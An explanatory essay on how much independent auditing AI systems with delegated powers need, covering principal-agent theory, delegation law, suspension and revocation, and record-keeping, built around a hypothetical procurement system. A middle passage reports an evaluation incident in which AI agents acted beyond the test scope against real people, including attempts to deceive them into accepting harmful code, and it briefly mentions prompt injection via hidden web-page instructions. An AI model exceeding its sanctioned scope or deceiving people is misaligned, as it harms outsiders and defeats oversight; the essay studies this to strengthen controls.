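# How much independent auditing an AI system with broad delegated powers needs

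## What is delegated to an AI system, and what an audit of it is

In an independent audit of an AI system, outsiders check what the system does, or what its owners claim about it, against a stated standard. Such auditing has grown as people have given AI systems delegated authority, which is the power to act in another's name within stated limits, without approval of each act. A company may let an AI system pay its suppliers, an insurer may let one settle claims, and a laboratory may let one plan and run experiments. People set the limits beforehand and see the results afterwards, but the system acts alone in between.

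The developer is the organisation that trains and maintains an AI model, and the deployer is the one that puts an AI system to work and gives it authority. One company can be both, but a city government that buys software is only a deployer.

### What the principal cannot see

Economists have studied delegation between people for half a century as the principal-agent problem. In the classic 1976 account by Michael Jensen and William Meckling, as restated in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. This creates costs wherever the agent's interests or information differ from the principal's. The principal pays for monitoring, and the agent bears the cost of bonding, meaning commitments and constraints that reassure the principal. Some residual loss remains because the agent's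 decisions still differ from those the principal would have made.

The information gap takes two main forms. In adverse selection, or hidden information, the principal cannot judge the agent's abilities and character before handing over the job. In moral hazard, or hidden action, the principal cannot tell afterwards whether the agent did the job faithfully. Both apply to software. A public body that buys an AI purchasing system cannot fully know what it has bought, and once the system is running, the body sees orders and invoices but not the steps that led to them. The system also takes in material that the principal never reads, such as a vendor's web page, and may act on information the principal would have rejected.

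The literature is divided on whether a principal-agent problem also requires the agent to have different goals. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) bases its case on both unequal information and conflicting goals. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) emphasizes information. If both sides knew the same things, the principal could in theory write a contract that gave even an agent with quite different goals a reason to serve it faithfully. The second view is more useful for auditing, because a bad contract award looks the same from outside whether it came from a misread invoice or from a goal that training instilled by accident, and the body needs to find it either way.

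Two things change when the agent is software. First, an employer can promote or dismiss a human buyer, and a prosecutor can charge one, but these incentives have no obvious counterpart for an AI system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore relies instead on monitoring, through human review, and on bonding, through limits built into the system. Second, as *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out, the agent does not stay fixed after delegation. A developer can replace the model under a purchasing system overnight, and the system then behaves differently while keeping the same authority.

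A public body should monitor its own AI system, but the system should also be checked from outside, because the body may not report what it finds. The body is itself an agent, acting for the government that funds it and for the citizens that government serves. It may watch its AI system closely and still have reasons to keep quiet about what it sees, since it chose the vendor, promised savings, and would have to reopen the contracts. Its monitoring cannot ensure that citizens learn of problems, because the body controls which findings are released. An independent auditor, one that the audited party does not control and cannot punish for an unwelcome finding, exists to give citizens the information the body might withhold.

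### What makes a grant of power wide

The word "autonomous" is too imprecise for deciding how much checking an AI system needs, because a system's authority can be broad in four separate ways.

Autonomy is how long a system acts before a person reviews what it has done. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, treat it as a matter of degree. Their example of high autonomy is a procurement agent that reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions without anyone approving the steps in between. A classifier that scores an application for a person to decide has little autonomy, and they consider an ordinary model audit enough for it.

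Breadth is the range of tasks and tools the grant covers. A system that can only reorder printer paper can go wrong in few ways, and an auditor can list most of them in advance. If the same system also has a browser, an email account and the right to negotiate, the list becomes open-ended.

The size of the stakes also matters, both the worst plausible loss from a single act and the total loss over all acts. These can differ greatly, since a system may make only trivial decisions but repeat the same fault in a great many of them.

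Irreversibility is the share of the damage that nobody can undo once someone notices it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, observe that a rollback can restore a software repository, but a message already sent stays public. They conclude that human attention should come before consequential acts that are hard to reverse, because a checkpoint placed after a payment only records consent too late. Similarly, an audit after the fact protects against a reversible error nearly as well as prior approval would, if it comes soon enough, but after an irreversible error it can only help prevent harm to others.

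Each dimension involves a trade-off. Wider rights to act save the principal the labour of review, which is often the reason for granting them, but raise the residual loss because more actions can go wrong. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that the government no longer had the resources to keep a person in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted agents with "minimal privileges, minimal role" and continuous monitoring of networks and tools. In the terms used here, he proposed raising autonomy and reducing breadth to compensate.

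### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

AI systems have only recently become able to do long tasks unsupervised. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks this ability using a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have grown fast. However, the tasks are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, and a 50% success rate is far too low for a system that pays bills. Time horizons therefore show how long a task people can delegate, but give little evidence of how safely they can delegate it.

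Governments have announced more delegation to AI systems than they have carried out, and Albania is the best-known case. In September 2025 Reuters (2025) reported that the country had appointed an AI bot named Diella as a minister who would "manage and award all public tenders". DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella and made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for the "virtual minister", that the constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and that a month after the announcement there was no evidence that the system had a real part in decisions. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, a law firm's note, describes a design in which a human procurement expert reviews Diella's recommendations at each stage.

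Little of that had changed a year later, and letting an AI award contracts was still a plan in Albania. On 17 November 2026 the public broadcaster ran a report by Kalemi (2026), *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, whose headline described "Minister Diella" presenting a new model of centralised purchasing. The government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, says that technology supports every step of the process while humans still make the decisions. It quotes Rama as ready to start building the new electronic system.

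Utah delegated more power to an AI system, with less publicity. State and federal law do not allow an AI program to handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived those requirements for a pilot, and the federal drug regulator signalled that it did not plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes Utah as the first US state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, and reports that the state's medical board wants the pilot halted. The power is medical rather than administrative and covers only renewals, but it is a real power that a government knowingly let an AI system use without a person's approval. Larger grants of power may follow. The United Arab Emirates aims to use AI agents to transform half of its government operations within two years (Gokulan,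 *UAE's next AI leap*, 2026).

### A procurement system as the running example

Suppose a public body authorizes an AI system to buy goods and services for its departments. The example is hypothetical, because no public body is known to have handed over its purchasing entirely. The system reads each request, compares offers, picks a supplier and places the order. It makes 100,000 of these decisions a month, averaging $2,000 each, and no person approves individual decisions. Officials set the budget and the purchasing rules, and they can change or withdraw the system's authority. The body did not train the system's underlying model, so it is a deployer and not a developer.

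The money comes to $200 million a month, or $2.4 billion a year. People could approve every decision, but at five minutes each, 100,000 approvals would take more than 8,300 hours a month, the full-time work of about fifty people. Five minutes is also hardly enough to find out whether a rejected offer was better than the winning one.

The example scores unevenly on the four dimensions. Autonomy is high, and breadth is moderate because the system does one kind of job over many kinds of goods. Irreversibility varies. The body can cancel an order before delivery, but it can't recover money paid to a supplier that has since dissolved, or bring back a small firm that failed because it didn't get a contract it should have won.

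The stakes need the most care, because the average value of a decision misleads in two ways. First, it can hide a few very large decisions. If 99,000 of the decisions were worth $1,000 each and the other 1,000 were worth $101,000 each, the average would still be $2,000, but 1% of the decisions would account for about half of the money. Second, it doesn't show how small faults add up when one system repeats them. A bias in how the system compares offers that raised prices by 1% would cost $2 million a month, even if no single order looked wrong. Fifty human buyers would each have different bad habits, some of which would cancel out.

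### Audit, evaluation, monitoring and human oversight

People use these four words loosely, sometimes interchangeably, and a deployer can offer one when another is needed.

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do under conditions the tester sets. For the purchasing system, a tester might submit invented requests involving a supplier whose web page contains hidden instructions, and count how often the system follows them. Monitoring is ongoing observation of the system's actions while it is in use, through tools such as a dashboard of orders or an alarm that goes off when one supplier's share jumps. Human oversight means that a person has the authority, information and time to stop or change what the system is doing. Shi and DiFranzo add that a person "in the loop" has no meaningful control if they receive the wrong evidence, or receive it only after the system has acted.

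An audit is a structured check of claims or conduct against a standard, using evidence the auditor has gathered or verified, and it ends in a stated conclusion. It may draw on evaluation, monitoring and oversight, since an auditor may run evaluations, read the monitoring records and ask whether the overseers ever stopped anything. Those three lack the standard and the conclusion. A dashboard may show that one supplier won 40% of the orders, but it does not settle whether the purchasing rules allow that, and nobody has to explain the figure until someone with the authority to ask does so. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms a little differently, using "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation behind it, but it also treats an audit as a systematic process that gives assurance about a claim or a standard.

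Monitoring is by far the easiest of these controls to find in practice. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents on AI agents, 46 of them research papers, and noted which controls a reader could clearly identify. They found clear records of what the agent did in 37 documents, the placement of checkpoints in 6, the independence of whoever validated the work in 4, and means of recovery in 2. They picked the sample by hand, and a control may exist even if a public document doesn't show it. But the imbalance is large, and it is consistent with their warning that the ability to observe a system can become a substitute for holding someone accountable for it.

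### Limited and reasonable assurance

Audits also differ in how much confidence their conclusions justify, and accountants distinguish two levels. In a reasonable assurance engagement, such as the yearly audit of a company's accounts, the auditor collects enough evidence to state a positive opinion, for example that the accounts give a true and fair view. This provides high but never absolute confidence. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less, mainly questioning staff and looking for figures that do not fit, and states the conclusion in negative form, saying that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest the accounts are wrong.

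To give limited assurance on the purchasing system, an auditor might interview the officials, read their reports, look at the trend in prices and say that nothing seemed wrong. To give reasonable assurance, the auditor might take a sample of the month's 100,000 decisions, rework each one from the original offers, and state that the system kept to the purchasing rules within a given margin of error. A minister could report either result as "the auditors found no problem".

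Brundage and colleagues apply the idea to AI developers with a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels. Like accountants, they stress the difference between error and fraud. A lighter audit can catch honest mistakes but is much less likely to catch deliberate deception, because it relies on what the audited party chooses to hand over. They would make audits deeper the more harm a wrong conclusion could do and the stronger the incentive to cut corners.

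### The system and the organisation that runs it

"An audit of the AI" can mean an audit of the system itself or of the organisation that runs it. Auditing the system means checking whether it follows the rules and how often it fails. Auditing the organisation means finding out who set the limits, who can change them, what happens when an alarm goes off, and whether anyone reads the complaints.

Brundage and colleagues argue that the organisation is the more important level to audit, because examining only one part can lead to what they call abstraction error, a wrong conclusion drawn from a correct finding about that part. They are writing about developers, but several of their examples apply equally to deployers. An auditor may examine the best-behaved system while the organisation also runs a riskier one with wider permissions. Parts that are safe alone may be unsafe together. Settings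 may also change after the audit. In the purchasing example, an official who relaxes a fraud filter in a busy week, or lets the system search a new supplier database, changes the system without changing the model. The auditor's finding is still true of last month's version, but it doesn't cover the one now in use.

Auditors still need to test the system itself. An organisation can have clear responsibilities, complete minutes and a well-rehearsed incident plan while its system overpays by 1%, and interviews will not reveal the error to an auditor if the staff do not know about it. An auditor can use the organisation's records to determine which versions of the system a finding covers and for how long it holds, but must examine the system's decisions to reach that finding.

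A deployer's auditor also usually has less access to the model than a developer's auditor does. The public body rents a model whose internals it cannot inspect, and its auditor can usually see no more of the model than the body can. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's frontier model is therefore fully credible only if the model has been audited separately.

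## Limits on the grant of power, and ways of taking it back

The terms of a grant determine how much an auditor has to check. If the public body's payment software refuses every supplier outside an approved register, the auditor has to test that refusal and find out who can edit the register, but no longer has to search 100,000 orders a month for payments to unapproved suppliers. If officials have only told the purchasing system to prefer reputable suppliers, the auditor has to read orders one by one and decide what "reputable" meant. When an instruction is loose enough, there may be no breach to find, because almost any order can be defended.

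Governments faced this problem with human agents long before software. The best-documented case is a private company that came to govern much of India.

### The East India Company

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, so a trading company was now taxing tens of millions of people. Its directors governed by letter from London. Letters took about six months to arrive, so the Company's officers in Calcutta had usually acted before any order reached them, and many made private fortunes. After a famine in Bengal and a financial crisis, the Company asked the British government for a loan in 1772. Parliament lent the money and imposed terms in return.

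Parliament's Regulating Act of 1773 created a governor-general of Bengal and a council of four whose majority could bind him. It also banned officers from taking presents, provided for a royal court in Calcutta, and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about revenue and government, though ministers still could not rewrite an order. As a check, the council mostly produced deadlock. Three of its members arrived from Britain hostile to Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, and outvoted him for two years, until one of them died and Hastings regained control with his casting vote. Bringing accusations to the council was also risky. Nandakumar, a Bengali official, accused Hastings of bribery in 1775, and within months the new court had tried him for an older forgery and hanged him. Historians still dispute whether Hastings was involved, but the hanging gave other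 potential accusers good reason to keep quiet.

Pitt's India Act of 1784 went further. It set up a Board of Control, made up of ministers and other privy councillors, with power over the Company's civil, military and revenue business. The Board could read dispatches, alter the directors' drafts and send orders of its own, while the directors kept the trade and most appointments. This power to direct the Company lasted until the Crown took over the government of India in 1858, but the Board's orders could travel only as fast as the mail. Parliament condemned schemes of conquest in the same Act and restricted the governor-general's freedom to start wars, yet the Company's territory grew enormously over the following decades, as governors acted first and explained afterwards. Parliament also weakened the check on the governor-general within India by letting him override his council from 1786.

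Hastings left India in 1785. The House of Commons, with Edmund Burke leading the case, impeached him in 1787 for misconduct and corruption, and his trial before the House of Lords opened the next year. It sat on and off for seven years and ended in 1795 with his acquittal. The impeachment made a former governor answer in public for his treatment of people who had no vote in Britain. Burke could build much of his case from the Company's own papers, because the Company required its officers to record their deliberations. But the trial took back no power, since Hastings had already given up his office, and it reversed none of the acts in the charges. The verdict also came ten years after he left office, too late to give his successors much guidance about what they could do.

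The most useful limit on the Company may have been that its charter expired. Parliament renewed it for twenty years in 1793, 1813 and 1833, and each renewal was a fixed occasion to hold an inquiry and narrow the terms. The Company lost its monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833. Because the Company had to ask for its powers again at each renewal, Parliament could reduce them without first proving wrongdoing.

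### What courts require of a grant

American courts hold that Congress may not hand over its power to make laws, but may leave an agency discretion in carrying them out if it gives enough guidance. In *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that let the president adjust customs duties to match differences in production costs, because Congress had laid down an "intelligible principle". The Court found no adequate principle in *Schechter Poultry* (1935), where the president could approve "codes of fair competition" that trade groups had drafted. It has ruled against Congress on this ground only twice, both times in 1935.

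The Supreme Court of the United States, in *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Consumers' Research et al* (2025), restated the test in a dispute over a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet services for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Carriers pay into the fund at a rate that the Federal Communications Commission sets each quarter, which was 25.2% of the relevant revenue in early 2022. The challengers argued that Congress had to fix a number, either a rate or a ceiling, and three dissenting justices largely agreed. The majority of six replied that a law could contain a number and still limit almost nothing, as it would if it let the Commission collect any amount up to $5 trillion. The actual statute set both a floor and a ceiling without a number, by telling the Commission to collect what was "sufficient" for services that met stated conditions.

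Two parts of that reasoning apply to AI systems. First, broader powers require more guidance, so a body that affects the whole economy needs more of it than one that defines a technical term. Second, the standards have to be clear enough for courts and the public to "ascertain whether the agency" obeyed them. An auditor needs equally clear standards. A budget of $200 million a month limits what the purchasing system can spend, but an auditor can't use it to tell a good order from a bad one.

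The case also involved a private company, which administers the fund and prepares the projections behind the rate. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* describes a separate American rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits private actors' exercise of congressional power. In *Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set hours and wages for the rest. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite*, it accepted a scheme in which coal companies proposed prices and an agency could approve, reject or change them. The Court allowed the fund administrator's role under *Sunshine Anthracite* because the administrator makes no policy and its figures take effect only when the Commission agrees.

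The challengers objected that the Commission rubber-stamped those figures. The Court replied that the rate of rejection was legally irrelevant and hard to interpret. Few rejections might mean that nobody was paying attention, that the two bodies settled their differences informally beforehand, or that the task was too narrow to leave much to dispute. The same explanations are possible when a public body's officials approve 99.9% of an AI system's recommendations. A court can stop once it has established that the officials had the final say, but an auditor has to find out which explanation is true, for instance by inserting faulty recommendations and counting how many the officials catch.

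European law started out stricter. In *Meroni* (1958), a case about bodies that ran a subsidy scheme for scrap metal, the Court of Justice held that a European institution could delegate only powers it had, and only clearly defined executive powers whose use it could supervise. The institution could not delegate wide discretion, because the delegate's choices would then replace its own.

The court relaxed this in 2014. After the financial crisis, the EU had given its securities regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), emergency power to restrict short selling, which means selling borrowed or not yet owned shares in the hope that their price will fall. The United Kingdom argued that this gave ESMA very wide political discretion. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the power in its *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014)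 because of the conditions attached to it. ESMA could act only against a threat to markets or financial stability with effects across borders, and only where national authorities had done nothing or too little. It had to weigh the side effects, consult the European Systemic Risk Board, notify national authorities, and review each measure at least every three months. The powers were therefore "precisely delineated" and open to judicial review. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU?* (2014) notes that the court also distinguished the case from *Meroni* because the EU legislature had created ESMA, whereas the scrap-metal bodies existed under private law.

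The court seems to have moved from asking how much judgment a delegate exercises to asking how well the grant confines that judgment. This is a narrower change than some commentators saw when they concluded that little was left of *Meroni*. The second question is more useful for an AI system, which must exercise judgment to be worth using. However, neither doctrine governs a city that buys purchasing software, because both limit what legislatures and European institutions may delegate. Neither determines whether a lawful grant is wise.

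### Tucker's principles for independent agencies

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks when it is wise for a democracy to give power to an agency that elected politicians cannot easily overrule, such as a central bank. He sets demanding conditions. The legislature must be able to state the agency's goal, and society's preferences about that goal should be reasonably settled. An independent agency should solve a problem politicians have in keeping their own promises, such as the temptation to lower interest rates before an election. There should be good reason to expect the agency's tools to work. And the agency should not have to make major choices about who gains and who loses, which belong to elected representatives.

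Tucker adds rules for designing the grant. The legislature should set out the agency's purpose, its powers and the procedures for using them. The agency should publish the principles by which it will use its discretion and be open enough for the legislature to judge its performance and the regime. The law should also settle in advance what happens when an emergency takes the agency to the limit of its powers, so that the agency does not improvise new ones.

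Most of this fits the purchasing system. Officials can state the goal of buying paper at the lowest price for a given quality, and they can test how well the system meets it. Deciding how much extra to pay to support local firms is a choice about winners and losers, so the council should set the percentage and let the system apply it. But Tucker's reason for independence does not apply here. He wants it to be hard for politicians to overrule a central bank because their interference is the problem he is trying to solve. A public body gives an AI system authority to save labour, and has no comparable reason to limit its own power to intervene. It can therefore require a clear mandate, as Tucker does, but make the grant much easier to revoke than a central bank's.

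### The same limits for an AI system

Permissions are the first limit to set, because they determine which acts are possible. The purchasing system needs to read requests and offers, write to suppliers and place orders. It doesn't need to add suppliers to the register, change the bank details on file or edit its own logs. The body should enforce these limits in the payment and records software, because a limit that exists only in the AI system's instructions works only if the system follows them. The auditor can test a limit in the software by attempting the forbidden act from the system's account.

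Spending caps limit the loss from any permitted act. Splitting a purchase into smaller orders can get around a cap on single orders, even unintentionally. For example, five orders of $9,000 each stay under a $10,000 limit. The body therefore also needs caps per supplier and per month, and someone has to add up related orders. Caps do not prevent small, repeated errors, because a system that overpays by 1% on every order can stay below all of them.

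Human approval works best where a mistake would be large or hard to undo. The uneven version of the previous section's example has 99,000 monthly orders of $1,000 and 1,000 orders of $101,000. If officials approve only the larger orders and spend half an hour on each, the work takes 500 hours a month, or about three full-time people, and covers just over half of the money. An auditor could check their approvals directly and concentrate on repeated faults among the small orders, where no single error can cost more than $1,000. The approval requirement should also cover acts that involve little money but have lasting effects, such as removing a firm from the register.

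An expiry date reverses the burden of proof, as the Company's charter did. If the grant lapses after six months unless officials renew it, someone has to produce evidence that the system should still have it. Automatic renewal is worth little, so the body should decide in advance what evidence it will require and who may refuse renewal. A developer may also change the model the day after a renewal, so a calendar date can miss the changes that matter most.

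Suspension stops new acts, so its value depends on how soon someone notices a fault. If the orders are spread evenly over a 30-day month, the system commits about $280,000 an hour. If a body can suspend the system within an hour of an alarm, the system commits at most about $280,000 more. If the alarm comes three days late, the system has already placed about $20 million in orders.

Reversal means undoing what the system has already done, and the body has to arrange for it beforehand. It can write cancellation rights into its contracts, hold payments for a few days, and keep a list of every open order the system has placed. Without that list, officials who switch the system off may not know what they still owe.

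### A suspension and a conditional return

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had to suspend its own work in the summer of 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of cyber capabilities in which seven models attempted a security challenge in 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were off so that the test would show the models' full abilities. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test, including attempts to deceive people into accepting harmful code. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant.

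In this incident, AISI took much longer to notice the unsanctioned actions than to stop them. The actions ran from 25 to 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and within an hour AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most evaluation activity, though further work remained.

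This is close to a model suspension in several respects. AISI stopped more than the failing runs, published its reasons, named the conditions before it met them, and brought the work back in stages. The weakness is that AISI both wrote the conditions and announced that it had met them. It had said in August that it intended to have METR, which measures AI time horizons, conduct an independent review, and was still settling the scope. A public body that suspends a purchasing system would be under more pressure to declare the problem solved, because its departments would be waiting for supplies. An outsider should judge whether that body has met the conditions.

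### Authority that shrinks when the evidence does

AISI reduced authority after a failure. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, proposes reducing it earlier, when an organisation can no longer show how a system used its power. Han calls the shortfall the Verifiability Gap and the remedy evidence-contingent delegation. For a single decision, the gap is

G = max(0, R − V)

where R is the verification that the delegated authority requires and V is the verification that the retained evidence can support. (In Han's fuller notation, R also depends on the standard of evidence, and V depends on that standard, on who is checking and on how long afterwards.) A system that only summarizes a loan application needs little evidence, and one that refuses the loan needs a lot, even if the model is identical. When R exceeds V, the organisation can keep better records of the reasons, preserve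 the exact software and data so that someone can rerun the decision, or take authority away. If a vendor will not let a customer preserve the model, Han's advice is to run a model locally or delegate less.

V can fall without anyone at the organisation doing anything. Han put 32 invented financial cases through four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus model spanning 185 days. The second release gave the same usual verdict as the first in every case, but the later releases agreed with the first in only about 91% of cases. The newest model also did not accept a setting that testers use to make outputs more repeatable. Han then set language models aside and compared two versions of a simple statistical credit model, the second fitted to more data. Their overall accuracy was almost identical, but 23 of 1,937 decisions changed. In one, the applicant's risk score moved from 0.5580 to 0.5488, which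 changed the decision from denial to referral. An auditor with only the new version could not reproduce the denial, and an explanation drawn from that version would be for a referral that was never made.

For this reason Han wants officials to reauthorize a system whenever its model, its arrangement of agents or the retained evidence changes materially. This corrects the weakness of a fixed expiry date. But keeping old versions and complete records uses storage and computing power and slows a system down, a burden Han calls a verifiability tax.

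The formula is much harder to use than the principle. R and V have no natural common unit, so nobody can subtract one from the other as they stand. Han supplies a unit from information theory:

G = max(0, H(T | Y) − H(B))

Here Y is the action, T is the process that led to it, ignoring immaterial differences, and B is the retained record. H measures uncertainty in bits. If eight equally likely processes could have led to the same order, the record must hold at least three bits for the auditor to identify the right one, since 2³ = 8.

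This can be calculated for a toy example, but there are three obstacles in practice. First, Han acknowledges that H(B) counts all stored information, relevant or not, so three bits about the weather would close the gap in the eight-process example. Second, the corrected measure is the uncertainty that remains about the process after the auditor has read the record, and calculating it requires knowing which processes were possible and how likely each one was. For a language model, that means running the original version many times. If the vendor has withdrawn that version, the gap becomes impossible to estimate just when it matters. Third, the calculation doesn't account for the size of the authority. A $50 order that passes through ten agents can require more bits than a $5 million order that passes through one, unless someone uses judgment to set a stricter standard for the larger order.

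Han measures only reproducibility, not how well retained explanations reflect the real reasons, and does not estimate a numerical gap for any decision. The experiments show why a gap of zero would not be enough. A small model that made a single call with its randomness switched off repeated its decisions and complete record perfectly on 32 real credit applications. But it approved all of them, including 12 that the earlier statistical model had denied, so it should not have been given the power to decide even though anyone could verify how it did so.

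Auditors may not need to be able to rerun every decision. They cannot rerun a human buyer's decision, and have long managed by comparing the file with the rules. If the purchasing system must choose the cheapest offer that meets a specification, an auditor can check the result from the saved offers without knowing how the system reached it. Being able to rerun a decision matters more where the rule leaves room for judgment, as in scoring the quality of a bid.

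A cruder test would keep most of the idea. An auditor could draw a random sample of past orders in each category and ask the public body to justify each one from the records it kept. If the body can't justify 2 of 200 orders for office supplies and 60 of 200 for consultancy contracts, it should return consultancy contracts to human approval until its records improve. The failure rate doesn't measure the gap in bits, but officials can compute it and set consequences for it in advance.

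### Where limits fail

Vague mandates cause trouble even when nobody means to exceed them. AISI thought models with alignment training did not need to be told to stay away from real people, so it gave its agents no such instruction. *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes the institute's finding that clearer instruction might have prevented the behaviour. The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed that a better prompt might have avoided the particular deception, but said "there's no way to do this universally", because so much depends on context that the models do not grasp. In some runs, AISI also misconfigured the task, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not succeed within the intended scope. A purchasing system told to cut costs by 10% and never delay a delivery may also believe it cannot succeed within its limits.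 Officials should check that the system can achieve its goal within its limits, and enforce the most important limits in software.

Other limits fail because the role outgrows them. The East India Company went from trading to collecting revenue to governing, without anyone in London making a single decision to create an empire. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier generations of models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. OpenAI (2026) traced incidents at two outside testing partners to the way test configurations and controls combined with the growing capabilities of recent models. In both accounts, the permission stayed the same while the power it conferred increased. An auditor who only compared this year's permissions with last year's would miss that increase. The comparison also has to cover what the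 system can now do with its permissions and what officials have since added, such as a new database or a higher cap, since each addition may be too small to prompt a review.

Dependence is the hardest failure to repair. By 1773 Britain had an interest in the Company's survival because it was the Company's creditor and benefited from its trade. Parliament spent the next 85 years regulating a company that it could in principle have abolished. Users can become dependent on software in a similar way. Han examined more than 24 million US mortgage applications from 2019 to 2023 and found that two automated underwriting systems handled between 78% and 90% of automated credit decisions each year. More than a third of lenders sent over 99% of theirs through a single provider. These figures don't show how easily a lender could switch, but a lender with no working alternative can hardly threaten to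 leave.

The purchasing body would reach that point once its buyers had gone. Approving every order by hand would take about fifty people, and if the body has dismissed them, suspending the system would leave hospitals and schools short of supplies within weeks. Officials who know this will hesitate to suspend it, and they may prefer an auditor who gives them no reason to. Han adds that people who stop reviewing a system's work gradually lose the ability to review it. The body could keep a small team to handle 5% of orders by hand. That is 5,000 orders a month, which at five minutes each would take about 420 hours, or two to three people. The team could keep urgent orders moving during a suspension and train others if it lasted, though it could not replace the system. The body should also rehearse a shutdown to find out whether its officials can carry one out.

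## Records and reasons: the evidence an auditor works from

When an auditor reviews in June an order that the purchasing system placed in March, they can only work from the records someone kept. Officials may have set exact limits, but nobody can show that the system stayed within them without a record of what it did. Where the limits left room for judgment, the auditor also needs to know why the system chose as it did. American courts face the same problem when they review officials' decisions, and since the 1940s they have worked out what the record must contain.

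### What courts ask of officials

In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that an agency's order must be judged on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. Managers of a utility company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering their plans to reorganize it. The Commission found no fraud and accepted that they had bought openly and at a fair price. It still made them give up the shares at cost plus 4% interest, while other preferred shareholders received stock in the new company, because it believed that the courts' rules about trustees required this. The Court found that the courts had no such rule. The Commission also defended the order on a different ground, its long experience of how managers can control the timing of a reorganization. The Court agreed that the Commission could have acted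 on that experience, but sent the case back because it had not.

Courts are more lenient with Congress and lower courts than with agencies. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that courts uphold laws on grounds Congress never stated, and that an appeal court may affirm a judgment a lower court reached for the wrong reasons. The Court explained the difference in *Chenery*. Congress had entrusted the judgment to the Commission, so judges who supplied a better reason would be making the Commission's decision for it.

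A decision can be sound even if the reason given for it is bad. When the dispute returned to the Court in 1947 as *SEC v. Chenery Corp*, the Commission had rewritten its reasoning and reached the same outcome, and this time the Court upheld it. Justice Hugo Black had objected in 1943 that the Court could make the Commission "use more words" but that they would explain nothing further. His objection is stronger for software that can write ten pages of justification in seconds.

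*Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) concerned whether the government could defend a decision with reasons written afterward. Federal law barred the Secretary of Transportation from paying for a highway through a public park if a "feasible and prudent" alternative existed. The Secretary approved a six-lane road through a park in Memphis without explaining why no other route would do. When residents and conservation groups sued, the government defended him with affidavits written for the lawsuit. The Court rejected these as after-the-fact rationalizations and ordered a review of the full record that had been before the Secretary when he decided. The law did not require him to write formal findings, but if he had written them at the time, judges would have needed a strong showing of bad faith before questioning officials about their thinking. Judges normally avoid such questioning,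 but the Court said that without findings it might be the only way to review the decision effectively.

In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court checked the federal road safety agency's reasons against the evidence. The agency had required carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, then withdrew the rule because most carmakers planned to fit belts that owners could detach. The Court agreed that this might be a reason to stop accepting detachable belts, but the agency had not explained why it did not require airbags instead. The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts to its choice. A reviewer who finds an obvious alternative missing from the file can conclude that the agency did not think the decision through, but not that the alternative was better.

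An official can satisfy all these requirements and still give a reason that is not the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had added a citizenship question to the 2020 census, supposedly because the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that his own department had gone to great lengths to obtain that request. A law firm's note, Gibson Dunn's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), describes the stated reason as "reasonable and reasonably explained", but the Court rejected it as contrived. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions", as quoted in The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019). Five days after the ruling, the government announced that the census form would not include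 the question, according to a Congressional Research Service Legal Sidebar (2019). The department's first record would not have exposed the pretext, so the challengers had to obtain internal papers and question officials.

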